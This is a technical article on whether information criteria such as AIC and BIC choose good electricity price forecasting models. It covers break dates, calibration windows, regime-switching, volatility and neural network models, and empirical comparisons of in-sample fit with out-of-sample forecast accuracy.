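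A penalty of only 2 for the break date makes false breaks more likely. When a forecaster searches the middle 70% of a window for a break in one coefficient and there is none, the best date still improves the fit by more than 4 points about a third of the time, and by more than 8 points only about 7% of the time. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) reports that ordinary AIC often finds far too many breaks in practice.

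BIC also has a modified version, by Zhang and Siegmund. For one shift in the average level, its penalty is $3\ln n$ plus a term that depends on the position of the break, compared with $2\ln n$ in ordinary BIC. If the break is 30 days before the end of a 730-day window, the penalty is about 16.5 points instead of 13.2. In Nakajima and Ninomiya's simulations, their version of AIC tended to bring the fitted model closer to the true process than BIC did. They cite an earlier comparison in which BIC was best at finding the true number of breaks, but closeness to the true process matters more for forecasting.

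### Choosing a calibration window

Most price forecasters drop old data instead of modeling breaks explicitly, and they can't use AIC to decide how much to drop. The table shows the expected squared coefficient error in the break example for regressions that end on the same day.

| Calibration window | No break | 30 days after the break |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 56 days | 0.0045 | 0.039 |
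| 84 days | 0.0030 | 0.069 |
| 730 days | 0.0003 | 0.147 |
| Average of the 56-day and 730-day estimates | 0.0014 | 0.082 |

The best window depends on whether a break has occurred, which the forecaster usually doesn't know in time.

One solution is to choose the estimation window that would have given the best forecasts in the past, as Fezzi and Mosetti did in *Size Matters* (2020). They compared ten models and a naive forecast for each hour in the Nordic and Italian markets. They used 2014 data for the first estimates, chose the best window for each model and hour from forecasts for 2015, and tested those choices on 2016. The windows they considered ranged from a few days to 350 days, and they also included one that kept growing.

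The simplest model has two parameters, an intercept and the effect of forecast demand. For the Nordic price between 9 and 10 a.m. in 2016, its mean absolute error was €7.62 with a 300-day window and €3.19 with a six-day window. A regression with 14 parameters improved with more data instead, from €3.83 to €3.41, when it used a growing window that contained two to three years of data. The two-parameter model has no past prices among its inputs, so a long window leaves it with an outdated price level. With six days of data, its intercept follows the recent level. The two-parameter model had the lowest error in 13 of the 24 Nordic hours but in only 2 of the Italian ones.

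Across both markets, the best model with a selected window beat the best model with a 300-day window in 39 of 48 hours. This probably overstates the benefit of selecting the window, because the windows were selected on 2015 data but the winning models seem to have been picked on their 2016 errors. At 10 a.m., for instance, the 14-parameter regression was best in 2015, but the comparison uses the two-parameter model. Comparing windows for a single model avoids this problem. For the 14-parameter regression in the Nordic market, the window selected on 2015 data beat the 300-day window in 19 hours, tied in one and lost in four. Past errors are therefore a useful guide to window length, although the best window can change from year to year.

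Many studies choose the window less formally. Uniejewski settled on 728 days after limited tests against three shorter windows.

### Averaging across windows

Averaging avoids having to pick one window. In the table above, the average of the 56-day and 730-day estimates beats the short window when nothing has changed and the long window after a break. Averaging also helps because the errors partly offset each other. If two forecasts have the same error variance and an error correlation of 0.8, their average has a root mean square error about 5% lower than either.

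LEAR shows this effect. Lago and colleagues scored the forecasts from each of its four windows and the simple average of those forecasts. The table gives the rMAE over a two-year test.

| Market | 56 days | 84 days | 1,092 days | 1,456 days | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic | 0.475 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.420 |
| Chicago area | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.476 |
| Belgium | 0.682 | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.604 |
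| France | 0.638 | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.543 |
| Germany | 0.469 | 0.458 | 0.431 | 0.437 | 0.395 |

The average beat the best single window in every market, by 3% in the Chicago area and 11% in the Nordic market, and its improvement over each single window was statistically significant. Including the short windows helped even though they were clearly worse than the long ones in four markets. The result was less uniform for squared errors. In Germany, the average had a root mean square error of 6.51, compared with 6.50 for the 1,456-day window.

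These tests predate the energy crisis. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) covers 2021 to 2024. It mainly presents a method for selecting similar past days, but its benchmarks compare a single 728-day window with two forecast averages, one over six windows (56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days) and the other over all 673 windows from 56 to 728 days. All the forecasts come from one ARX specification per market. The table gives root mean square errors, in euros per megawatt-hour for the European markets and dollars per megawatt-hour for New England.

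| Market | Forecast | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 728 days | 28.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| | Six windows | 23.8 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| | All windows | 25.3 | 45.1 | 27.2 | 34.5 |
| Spain | 728 days | 19.9 | 31.2 | 19.3 | 17.2 |
| | Six windows | 18.8 | 29.4 | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| | All windows | 18.8 | 30.3 | 17.4 | 15.3 |
| New England | 728 days | 12.1 | 22.8 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
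| | Six windows | 11.7 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| | All windows | 11.8 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 14.5 |

The six-window average beat the single window in 11 of 12 cases, with gains of 13% to 18% in Germany from 2021 to 2023. It also beat the average of all 673 windows in nine cases. Half of its windows are shorter than four months, compared with less than a tenth of the 673, so it responds faster to change. Serafin and Nitka don't report errors for any single short window, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from giving recent prices more weight. The LEAR results suggest that averaging itself helps, because the average also beat the short windows there.

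Some forecasters go beyond a simple average. *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) also starts from 673 windows, but bases the combination on the latest 182 days of forecasts. In his lecture, Weron describes a 2022 study that looks for breaks in past prices and leaves out the periods that don't resemble the latest one. One version keeps the three short windows of the six-window average and replaces the three long ones with the sample selected this way. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026), a study of battery trading, still includes a simple average over windows of 42, 70, 315 and 322 days.

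An averaged forecast has no AIC, so the forecaster needs to test it against later prices to find out whether it is more accurate than the individual forecasts.

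## Why do they mislead for regime-switching, volatility and neural network models?

AIC and BIC assume that the likelihood has one smooth peak and that the data determine every parameter. Regime-switching models and neural networks often break both assumptions, so counting their parameters gives the wrong penalty. Counting parameters is less of a problem for volatility models, but a model with a much lower AIC may produce almost the same price forecasts.

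### The penalty for a second regime

A linear regression with five coefficients has six parameters, including the error variance. With two regimes (unobserved states), it has ten coefficients, two variances and two switching probabilities, or 14 parameters. *Markov-Switching Model Selection Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Smith, Naik and Tsai, 2005) gives the general count as $NK+N^2$ for $N$ regimes and $K$ coefficients, so a third regime brings the total to 24. With 730 days of data, going from one regime to two adds 16 points to AIC's penalty and 53 to BIC's.

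AIC's 16-point penalty assumes that eight useless parameters improve the fit by 8 points on average. But if there is only one regime, the data can't determine all eight. Otranto and Scaffidi Domianello (2025) explain in *On using fuzzy clustering for detecting the number of states in Markov* that the switching probabilities then lose their meaning. Two regimes with the same coefficients and variance give the same likelihood whatever those probabilities are. The likelihood therefore has a flat ridge instead of a peak, so the expansion behind AIC and BIC fails, and the gain in fit no longer follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. In effect, estimation selects the group of days that a separate regression would fit best, much like a search for a break date.

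Significance tests for the number of regimes face the same difficulty. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (2023) derives the large-sample distribution of the likelihood ratio with a more elaborate expansion. Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour, in *Monte Carlo Likelihood-Ratio Tests for Markov Switching Models*, use simulation instead. In the simplest version of their test, the forecaster simulates many series from the one-regime model, fits the one-regime and two-regime models to each, and counts how often the likelihood improves by at least as much as it did with the real prices. The method can also test two regimes against three, but it requires fitting the models many times.

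### A regime that fits a single spike

A regime with its own variance can make the likelihood infinite. Suppose that the price on day $t$ comes from a spike regime with probability $w$ and otherwise from a normal base regime with density $g$. If the spike regime has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the density of the price is

$$f(p_t)=\frac{w}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(p_t-m)^2/2s^2}+(1-w)\,g(p_t).$$

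Suppose $m$ equals the price on one day, such as €994, and $s$ shrinks toward zero. On that day the first term is $w/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, which grows without limit. On all other days the first term vanishes, but the second keeps the density above zero. The likelihood of the whole series therefore goes to infinity, although the spike regime describes only one day.

Each tenfold cut in $s$ lowers AIC by 4.6 points, so no fixed penalty can stop AIC from falling as $s$ shrinks. A regime with five regression coefficients can fit five days' prices exactly, and each tenfold cut in $s$ then lowers AIC by 23 points. Real data can cause the same problem when several days have exactly the same price, such as zero.

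Estimation software usually stops at a lower, local peak of the likelihood, and which peak it finds depends on the starting values. Smith and colleagues set a lower limit on the variance of one regime relative to another. This keeps the likelihood finite, but if the best solution lies at the limit, the model's AIC depends on the limit the forecaster chose. It is safer to try many starting values and discard any solution in which a regime has only a few days and almost no variance.

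### Choosing the number of regimes

Smith and colleagues tested AIC on 1,000 simulated series of 250 observations. The true process had two regimes with three coefficients each, and the 20 candidate models had one to four regimes and one to five coefficients. AIC selected the right number of regimes in 581 runs and too many in the other 419. It selected the right number of both regimes and coefficients in 481 runs.

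Their alternative, the Markov-switching criterion, is

$$\text{MSC}=-2\ln\hat L+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_i(n_i+NK)}{n_i-NK-2},$$

where $n_i$ is the estimated number of days in regime $i$. The penalty is larger when a regime contains few days. With five coefficients, 730 days and a second regime that covers 5% of them, going from one regime to two costs 43 points, compared with 16 in AIC. The criterion was right about both regimes and coefficients in 992 of the 1,000 runs. When there was really only one regime, it chose one in 992 runs as well. A lighter version, which in large samples charges about 2 points for each coefficient and variance and nothing for the switching probabilities, did so in only 92.

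The criterion did much worse on autoregressions with 100 observations and more noise, where it was right in 402 runs. With two regimes and five coefficients, its formula also breaks down if a regime has 12 days or fewer, which is a practical problem for price spikes. In later simulations by others, BIC did better than this criterion and AIC did worse.

AIC looks better in the simulations by Otranto and Scaffidi Domianello. The table shows how often AIC and BIC selected the right number of regimes in series of 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

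| True process | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Two regimes, means 0 and 2 | 95.4% | 100% |
| Two regimes, means 0 and 1 | 89.9% | 72.6% |
| Two regimes, means 0 and 1, autoregressive | 21.1% | 1.9% |
| Three regimes, means 0, 2 and 4 | 94.3% | 88.2% |
| Three regimes, means 0, 2 and 4, autoregressive | 86.7% | 38.1% |

Both criteria work well when the regimes are far apart, and BIC misses more regimes when they overlap. Similarly, *On the determination of the number of regimes in Markov-switching autoregressive models* (Psaradakis and Spagnolo, 2003) found that penalised likelihoods identify the right number if the regimes differ enough and tend to persist. According to Otranto and Scaffidi Domianello's summary of that study, BIC tended to choose too few regimes, and AIC did well with long series and large differences between regimes.

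These results probably differ from those of Smith and colleagues because fewer parameters varied between regimes. In the simulations in the table, only the mean differed and all regimes shared one variance, so an extra regime couldn't narrow its own variance to fit a few observations. Smith and colleagues gave each regime its own coefficients and variance, which is closer to the models that forecasters use for price spikes. AIC is therefore likely to choose too many regimes in those models.

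Assuming the wrong error distribution also makes the number of regimes harder to identify. Otranto and Scaffidi Domianello fitted mixtures of normal distributions to data with two well-separated regimes. AIC selected the right number of regimes in 99% of runs with normal errors and in 89% with heavier-tailed ones. In an autoregressive case, AIC's success rate fell from 91% to 49% when the series responded differently after low and high values.

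Choosing the wrong number of regimes may not hurt the fit much. Otranto and Scaffidi Domianello also chose the number with a clustering method, which did badly when there were three regimes, and compared the resulting models with models that had the right number. The models chosen by clustering had significantly larger squared errors, at the 5% level, in only 3% to 23% of runs with three true regimes, and in none with two. However, these were in-sample errors, and the clustering method may have found the right number in some runs.

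### Checking the fit to electricity prices

Even if a ranking is reliable, the top model may still fit the data poorly. Janczura and Weron (2010), in *An empirical comparison of alternate regime-switching models for electricity spot prices*, therefore combined likelihoods with goodness-of-fit tests. They used daily average prices from two 1,463-day periods in each of three markets (Germany, New England and the PJM market in the eastern US), after removing seasonal patterns.

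Their test works as follows:

1. Assign each day to a regime using the probabilities estimated from the whole series.
2. Convert the prices in the base regime into residuals, so that the observations are roughly independent.
3. Compare their cumulative distribution with the one the model implies, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two.

The table compares three models, which have 7, 8 and 14 parameters. The AIC differences are calculated from these counts and the log-likelihoods that Janczura and Weron report. A p-value below 0.05 indicates a poor fit.

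| Market and period | Model | AIC compared with the simplest model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2001–2004 | Two regimes | 0 | 0.003 |
| | Two regimes, base variance depends on price | −47 | 0.005 |
| | Three regimes, base variance depends on price | −777 | 0.572 |
| New England, 2005–2008 | Two regimes | 0 | 0.125 |
| | Two regimes, base variance depends on price | −22 | 0.098 |
| | Three regimes, base variance depends on price | −97 | 0.106 |

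In Germany, letting the base variance depend on the price improved AIC by 47 points, but the model still failed the test. Adding a third regime for unusually low prices improved AIC by another 730 points and gave an acceptable fit. The problem of unidentified parameters hardly matters for a gain this large. In New England, letting the base variance depend on the price improved AIC but slightly lowered the p-value. Janczura and Weron point out that the likelihood averages over all days, while the test depends on the largest gap.

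It also helps to check whether the regimes make sense. Many earlier models of log prices classified sudden price drops as "spikes", and in some of them the average spike was below the normal price. The three-regime German model passed the test, but it classified 22% of days as price drops, which Janczura and Weron considered too many.

Simple summary statistics are a weaker check than a test of the whole distribution. In *Regime-switching models for electricity spot prices*, Janczura and Weron (2009) fitted four models to German prices from 2005 to 2009. All four closely matched the median and the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, but all failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with p-values below 0.001.

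The usual p-values for these tests are too high when the model's parameters were estimated from the same data, so passing is weaker evidence than it seems. The tests also ignore the order of the residuals and don't measure forecast accuracy. A forecaster can still use such a test to choose the number of regimes, as *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number of* (2023) proposes.

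### Searched thresholds

A threshold model switches regimes when an observed variable, such as forecast demand, crosses a threshold. The forecaster can see which regime applies but usually has to find the threshold by trying many values. If the two regimes have the same coefficients, the threshold doesn't affect the likelihood, so it can't be estimated from the data. If the coefficients differ, the likelihood jumps as the threshold changes, as it does with a break date. Counting the threshold as one ordinary parameter is therefore likely to make the penalty too small, and trying several threshold variables makes this worse.

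### Volatility models

Replacing a constant error variance with the GARCH equation from the introduction adds only two parameters. This count is slightly wrong if volatility is constant, because the coefficient $\alpha$ on yesterday's squared error is then zero, at the edge of its permitted range, and different combinations of the other two coefficients give the same variance. But electricity prices usually alternate so clearly between calm and volatile spells that the gain in likelihood far exceeds any reasonable penalty.

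The gain is mostly in predicting the range of likely prices. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is €10 on half of the days and €30 on the other half, a model with constant variance would give a 95% range of €44 either side of its forecast every day. That range would contain almost every price on calm days but only about 86% on volatile days. A model with the right variances would use €20 on calm days and €59 on volatile days.

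The price forecast changes too, but usually only a little. A model with a changing variance gives volatile days less weight in estimating the coefficients. With eight coefficients, 730 days and inputs unrelated to volatility, this lowers the expected squared forecast error by about 0.7%. The effect can be larger in practice. In the German tests by Hauzenberger and colleagues, a changing variance lowered the root mean square error by 2.6% when the coefficients were constant and by 0.4% when they drifted.

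AIC can therefore strongly favour a GARCH model even when a test on absolute errors shows no difference, and both results can be correct. A trader who bids using a single price forecast gains little from the GARCH equation, but someone who has to limit losses from price spikes may gain a lot.

With transformed prices, the variance can also affect the central forecast. If log prices have normal errors, the mean price is 2% above the median when the standard deviation is 0.2 and 8% above when it is 0.4. A GARCH model of log prices can thus improve forecasts of the mean, which matter for squared errors, without changing forecasts of the median, which matter for absolute errors.

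### Why counting network weights fails

A network with 247 inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units and 24 outputs, one for each hour of the next day, has 27,224 weights, including constants. Two years of data contain only 17,520 hourly prices. AIC's penalty would be 54,448 points, and BIC's, with $n=730$ days, about 179,000. Anyone choosing a model by either criterion would reject almost any such network, however well it forecasts.

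The number of weights is a poor measure of a neural network's flexibility because training normally stops well before the likelihood reaches its maximum. In early stopping, the forecaster sets some days aside and ends training when the error on those days stops falling. The network has the same number of weights after ten rounds of training as after a thousand, but it fits the training data much more closely after a thousand.

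The effect is easy to calculate for a linear regression trained in small steps from zero. Suppose that it has three uncorrelated inputs and that each step closes 50%, 5% and 0.5% of the remaining gap to their least-squares coefficients. After $t$ steps, the effective number of parameters is

$$(1-0.5^t)+(1-0.95^t)+(1-0.995^t).$$

This is 1.7 after 20 steps and 2.6 after 200, and approaches 3 only after many more. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, also limits how closely a network can fit the data.

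Redundant hidden units cause the same problem as a redundant regime. If a unit has no effect on the outputs, its 248 incoming weights can take any value. If two units are identical, any split of their effect between them gives the same outputs. The data can't determine these weights, so the likelihood has no regular peak even when training continues to the end.

*An investigation of model selection criteria for neural network time series forecasting* (Qi and Zhang, 2001) gave early evidence that the criteria fail for neural networks. It used AIC, BIC and several variants to choose networks for a stock index, an exchange rate and an interest rate. None of the criteria reliably predicted out-of-sample accuracy, and in-sample fit had no apparent connection with it. Such financial series are very hard to predict, so differences between forecasts may be mostly noise. Electricity prices have strong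 daily and weekly patterns, so the result may not fully apply to them.

### Alternatives to the parameter count

**Generalised degrees of freedom** extend the measure used earlier for drifting coefficients, how far each fitted price $\hat p_i$ follows its observed price $p_i$, to any method of fitting:

$$\text{GDF}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i\operatorname{cov}(\hat p_i,p_i).$$

For a network, the forecaster can estimate this by adding a little random noise to the prices, retraining, and measuring how much each fitted price changes with the noise added to that price. The result replaces $k$ in AIC, and it accounts for early stopping and dropout if every repetition includes them. The method needs an estimate of the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and perhaps a hundred training runs for each specification. Each run must start from the same random weights, or differences between starting points may outweigh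 the effect of the added noise.

**WAIC**, the widely applicable information criterion, needs a Bayesian version of the model. The forecaster draws many sets of parameters from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible they are given the data. With $\bar f_t$ the average density of day $t$'s price over the draws, and $v_t$ the variance of its log density,

$$\text{WAIC}=-2\sum_t\left(\ln\bar f_t-v_t\right).$$

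The sum of the $v_t$ replaces the parameter count. In large samples WAIC agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, even when the data can't determine some parameters. WAIC becomes unreliable if a single day contributes a lot to the penalty, and a common warning threshold is $v_t = 0.4$. The $v_t$ of a price spike can easily exceed this, because small changes in the parameters can greatly change the density of an extreme price.

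**Singular BIC** corrects the approximation to the marginal likelihood. For models with unidentified parameters,

$$\ln p(\text{data})\approx\ln L(\theta^*)-\lambda\ln n+(m-1)\ln\ln n,$$

where $\theta^*$ reproduces the true process. The numbers $\lambda$ and $m$ depend on the shape of the likelihood around $\theta^*$. A regular model has $\lambda=k/2$ and $m=1$, which gives ordinary BIC. As an example of an irregular one, suppose that a second regime has an unknown probability and an unknown mean, that both regimes have the same known variance, and that the second regime doesn't really exist. Then $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. With 730 days, the penalty is 2.8 points instead of BIC's 13.2, so BIC greatly exaggerates the evidence against the second regime.

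However, $\lambda$ depends on the unknown true process. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC averages over the possible processes, but it needs $\lambda$ for each one, and mathematicians have worked out these values only for certain families of models. Watanabe's WBIC avoids needing $\lambda$ by averaging $-2\ln L$ over draws from a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power $1/\ln n$ (about 0.15 for 730 days).

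WAIC and WBIC both need draws that cover the whole posterior, which is feasible for a small regime-switching model but very hard for a network with 27,224 weights. All these methods also assume that future prices come from the same process as past ones. For most networks, scoring forecasts of later prices is simpler and more informative.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained forecasting models, which learn from large collections of time series and can then forecast a new series without further training, have no usable AIC. Their developers estimated the weights on other data, so the number of weights doesn't show how closely a model has adapted to electricity prices. If the training data contain none of the prices in a test, the right penalty for that test is zero, and the log score is an out-of-sample result. Some of these models don't produce a full probability density, so they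 have no likelihood.

*Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) tested six families of pretrained models on 2024 day-ahead prices from Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium. The models had between 8 million and 500 million parameters, except for TimeGPT, whose size was undisclosed. Each pretrained model received the latest week of prices and forecast the next day. For comparison, the study retrained conventional models every day on twelve weeks of prices.

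MSTL, a conventional method that separates a series into a trend, a daily cycle and a weekly cycle, performed most consistently. Chronos Bolt and Time-MoE were the best pretrained models and often came close to it. In France, the 48-million-parameter version of Chronos Bolt was significantly more accurate than MSTL at the 10% level, although according to the study's abstract, no pretrained model beat MSTL significantly.

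Larger models were not consistently more accurate. The versions of Chronos Bolt with 21, 48 and 205 million parameters did not differ significantly in accuracy in any of the five countries. TimesFM did worse with 500 million parameters than with 200 million. In Germany, no version of Chronos T5, an older model, significantly beat a forecast that repeats the previous day's prices.

Hornek and colleagues gave none of the models forecasts of demand, wind or solar output, so their results don't show how pretrained models compare with a good ARX model that uses those forecasts. Nearly all the pretrained models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

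## Do the models that fit past prices best also forecast best?

The models that fit past prices best often don't forecast best. In some comparisons of electricity price models, models that fit much better did not forecast clearly better, while in others the rankings by fit and by forecast accuracy were nearly the same. The studies below measure fit by in-sample errors or by a Bayesian criterion related to AIC, so they are only indirect evidence about AIC and BIC.

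### British prices in 2005 and 2006

In *The Forecasting Accuracy of Electricity Price Formation Models*, Nan, Bordignon and colleagues (2010) compared four kinds of model on UK Power Exchange prices for 380 working days from April 2005 to September 2006. They fitted separate models for each of five half-hours of the day. They first estimated the models on the 191 days up to the end of December 2005, then tested them on the other 189 days, re-estimating them every day on all the data so far.

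The simplest model is an ARMAX with three coefficients, for yesterday's price, yesterday's error and the margin of spare generating capacity. A linear regression drops yesterday's error and adds inputs such as forecast demand or the gas price. The time-varying parameter model lets the regression's coefficients drift, and the regime-switching model gives the regression two sets of coefficients. All four describe log prices with a smooth seasonal pattern removed, but Nan and colleagues converted the forecasts back to pounds per megawatt-hour before scoring them.

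The table shows mean squared errors. The last two columns cover the whole test, and the p-values come from the Diebold–Mariano test.

| Half-hour | ARMAX, in-sample | Regime-switching, in-sample | Time-varying, in-sample | Lowest error in the test, compared with ARMAX | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30–3:00 a.m. | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.4 | Time-varying, −21% | 0.39 |
| 8:30–9:00 a.m. | 72.8 | 23.4 | 21.6 | Regime-switching, −10% | 0.38 |
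| 1:30–2:00 p.m. | 159.9 | 69.0 | 76.1 | Time-varying, −30% | 0.18 |
| 6:30–7:00 p.m. | 820.5 | 449.3 | 67.4 | Regime-switching, −5% | 0.73 |
| 9:30–10:00 p.m. | 24.1 | 15.8 | 12.9 | Regime-switching, −9% | 0.45 |

For the evening peak, the time-varying model's in-sample error was 92% lower than ARMAX's, and the regime-switching model's was 45% lower. In the out-of-sample test, the best model beat ARMAX by only 5%, which chance could easily explain.

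A nonlinear model (a category that in this study includes models with drifting coefficients) had the lowest squared error in each of the five half-hours. But none of these gains was significant, and the percentages overstate each model's advantage because it was the best of several tested. ARMAX had the lowest absolute error in two of the five half-hours.

The clearest reversal was in the late evening. The time-varying model had the lowest in-sample squared error for those hours, but its out-of-sample forecasts were significantly worse than ARMAX's on both squared error (p = 0.02) and absolute error (p = 0.006).

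Nan and colleagues used AIC only to choose the inputs of the linear regression, by backward elimination, and then reused those inputs in the two nonlinear models. They compared the four kinds of model by in-sample error, with no penalty for complexity. They didn't report likelihoods, so we can't tell which kind would have had the best AIC or BIC.

The linear regression's results are the closest thing here to a test of AIC. The regression had a lower in-sample squared error than ARMAX in every half-hour, yet ARMAX had significantly lower absolute errors in the out-of-sample test in the early afternoon and late evening. This resembles the success of the small models in the study by Grivas and colleagues. However, ARMAX wasn't among the candidates that AIC compared, and its use of the previous day's error may explain its accuracy better than its size does.

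### Fitting with hindsight

The time-varying model's in-sample error of 67 is so low that its coefficients must have moved to follow individual price spikes. Nan and colleagues also fitted every model to data with the spikes dampened, and again measured the errors against the original prices. The time-varying model's error for the evening peak rose from 67 to 390, while ARMAX's rose only from 820 to 841. So about 40% of the time-varying model's advantage in fit over ARMAX came from tracking individual spikes, which doesn't help to predict the next one.

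Regime-switching models can benefit from hindsight too. Heydari and Siddiqui (2010), in *Valuing a gas-fired power plant*, estimated such a model for daily British prices from 2001 to 2004. In their model, a calm day had a 98% chance of being followed by another calm day, and a spike day had a 47% chance of being followed by another spike.

Suppose that the expected price is £40 in the calm regime and £100 in the spike regime. The day before a spike begins, the forecast is

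$$0.98\times40+0.02\times100\approx£41 .$$

Once the price is known, the model can classify the day as a spike, which gives a fitted value close to £100. So the model fits the spike well without having predicted it. It has useful information only on the day after a spike, when its forecast is about £68.

Nan and colleagues inferred the regimes from the whole estimation sample, so hindsight probably made their in-sample errors somewhat smaller. They also cite work by Clements and Krolzig on US national output, in which linear models forecast well even when a nonlinear model had generated the data.

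A likelihood built from one-step forecasts avoids most of this problem (see the section on drifting coefficients), so the gap between the models might have been much smaller by AIC than by in-sample error.

### The choice of linear benchmark

Karakatsani and Bunn (2008), in *Forecasting electricity prices*, reached a more favourable conclusion about drifting coefficients in the same country. They compared day-ahead forecasts from several models, including a time-varying regression and a regime-switching model. The most accurate models combined market fundamentals, such as demand and spare capacity, with time-varying coefficients. They let the coefficients vary to capture gradual changes as traders learned and as regulation and market structure evolved.

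The two results are easier to reconcile when we consider which linear model the time-varying model is compared with. A regression with fixed coefficients adapts slowly when the market changes. An ARMAX model adapts faster because it uses yesterday's price and error, which already reflect recent changes in slow-moving influences such as fuel costs. Nan and colleagues included ARMAX for this reason.

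Their early-afternoon results fit this explanation. Over the whole test, the time-varying model had significantly lower absolute errors than the fixed regression (p = 0.046), but its advantage over ARMAX wasn't significant (p = 0.16). Comparing it only with the fixed regression would have suggested that drifting coefficients improve forecasts. In the German study by Hauzenberger and colleagues, a model with constant coefficients also gave the best point forecasts.

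### Forecasts for tomorrow and for two months ahead

Kosater and Mosler (2005), in *Can Markov-regime switching models improve power price forecasts?*, found that whether the best-fitting models also forecast best depends on the forecast horizon. They used daily German prices from June 2000 to July 2004, averaged over all 24 hours and, separately, over the daytime peak. They compared a linear autoregression with four regime-switching models, all with the same weekend, holiday and seasonal terms. They estimated each model on an initial 800 days of data and forecast each of the next 100 days, then added a day to the sample and repeated the process, about 600 times in all.

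The linear model did about as well as the regime-switching models one or two days ahead, but the regime-switching models were clearly better 30 to 80 days ahead. The errors are on log prices, so it is hard to tell from them how many euros a spike would have cost the forecaster.

It may seem odd that a model of short-lived spikes should help most at long horizons. The linear model's forecast for $h$ days ahead is

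$$\mu+(1-\alpha)^h(x_T-\mu),$$

apart from the seasonal terms. Here $x_T$ is today's seasonally adjusted log price, $\mu$ is its long-run mean and $\alpha$ is the speed at which it returns to that mean. If the price closes 20% of the gap each day, only 0.1% is left after 30 days. Knowing today's regime becomes useless even sooner. With the switching probabilities from Heydari and Siddiqui, less than 2% of that information is left after five days.

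A forecast for two months ahead is therefore little more than the estimated mean plus the seasonal pattern. Spikes distort these estimates in the linear model, whereas a regime-switching model assigns most spikes to a separate regime. Kosater and Mosler give this as one reason for their result. One of their models even forecast better when they ignored its spike regime and used only the calm one. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from estimating normal prices better, which a forecaster could also do by making the linear model less sensitive to outliers.

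The timing of the spikes also helped the regime-switching models, as Kosater and Mosler acknowledge. One-day forecasts cover roughly days 1 to 604 of the test period, and 80-day forecasts cover days 80 to 683. The largest spikes were in the middle and the calm spells at the two ends, so forecasts at different horizons were tested on different mixes of calm days and spikes.

The one-day result is the relevant one for the day-ahead auction, and it agrees with the British finding that regime-switching models had no significant advantage over ARMAX. Other regime models have done better at short horizons. In *Point and interval forecasting of spot electricity prices* (2006), Misiorek, Trück and Weron compared linear and nonlinear models on Californian prices from before the market collapsed in the winter of 2000–2001. Threshold models gave better point forecasts than their linear counterparts,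 perhaps because their regimes depend on an observed variable, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess which one applies. Adding a GARCH equation generally made the point forecasts worse, although it usually improves the fit.

### Volatility models that won both comparisons

Gianfreda, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2022), in *Large Time-Varying Volatility Models for Hourly Electricity Prices*, found much closer agreement between fit and forecast performance. They modelled all 24 day-ahead prices jointly in Germany, Italy and Denmark, with data from 2016 to 2019. They used a rolling two-year window to forecast prices in 2018 and 2019.

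They measured fit with the deviance information criterion (DIC), a Bayesian counterpart of AIC. It averages −2 times the log-likelihood over the plausible parameter values and adds an effective number of parameters. Lower values are better. (One sentence in the study states the opposite, but the definition and the study's own choice of best models imply that lower is better.)

Each error in the table is a root mean square error divided by that of the simplest model, which uses only past prices and calendar variables. These summary figures are lower than most of the study's hourly errors, so they seem to refer to the day's average price.

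| Model | Germany: DIC | Error | Italy: DIC | Error | Denmark: DIC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices and calendar | 192,693 | 1 | 176,047 | 1 | 185,466 | 1 |
| + demand, wind, solar and fuels | 183,949 | 0.730 | 174,590 | 0.945 | 182,512 | 0.769 |
| + changing volatility | 165,651 | 0.668 | 162,306 | 0.898 | 155,119 | 0.785 |
| + heavy tails, estimated | 164,472 | 0.664 | 163,178 | 0.902 | 159,940 | 0.794 |
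| + heavy tails, fixed | 163,362 | 0.662 | 162,947 | 0.898 | 159,726 | 0.788 |

In Germany, DIC and forecast error rank the models in the same order. In Italy, the two rankings differ only by a tie for first place. In Denmark, a model with constant volatility had the lowest forecast error, although its DIC was more than 22,000 points worse than that of any model with changing volatility.

The disagreement between fit and forecast accuracy in the Danish study is smaller than it looks. Letting volatility change over time, with normal errors, improved the point forecasts at five of the eight individual hours in the study's main tables. It also slightly improved the predicted distribution of prices. On the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the accuracy of a whole distribution, the relative error was 0.778 with changing volatility and 0.783 without. DIC, like AIC, also rewards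 a better predicted distribution.

The size of a DIC difference was a poor predictor of the gain in forecast accuracy. In Germany, adding demand, renewables and fuel prices lowered DIC by about 8,700 points and the forecast error by 27%. Letting volatility change then lowered DIC by another 18,300 points but reduced the error by only 8%. In Denmark, adding the new inputs lowered DIC by about 3,000 points and the error by 23%, while letting volatility change lowered DIC by 27,400 points but raised the error by 2%.

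This agreement also overstates how well DIC would have worked as a selection tool. Gianfreda and colleagues calculated DIC on all four years of data, including the two test years. A forecaster choosing a model at the end of 2017 would have had only the first two years of data, which could have produced a different ranking.

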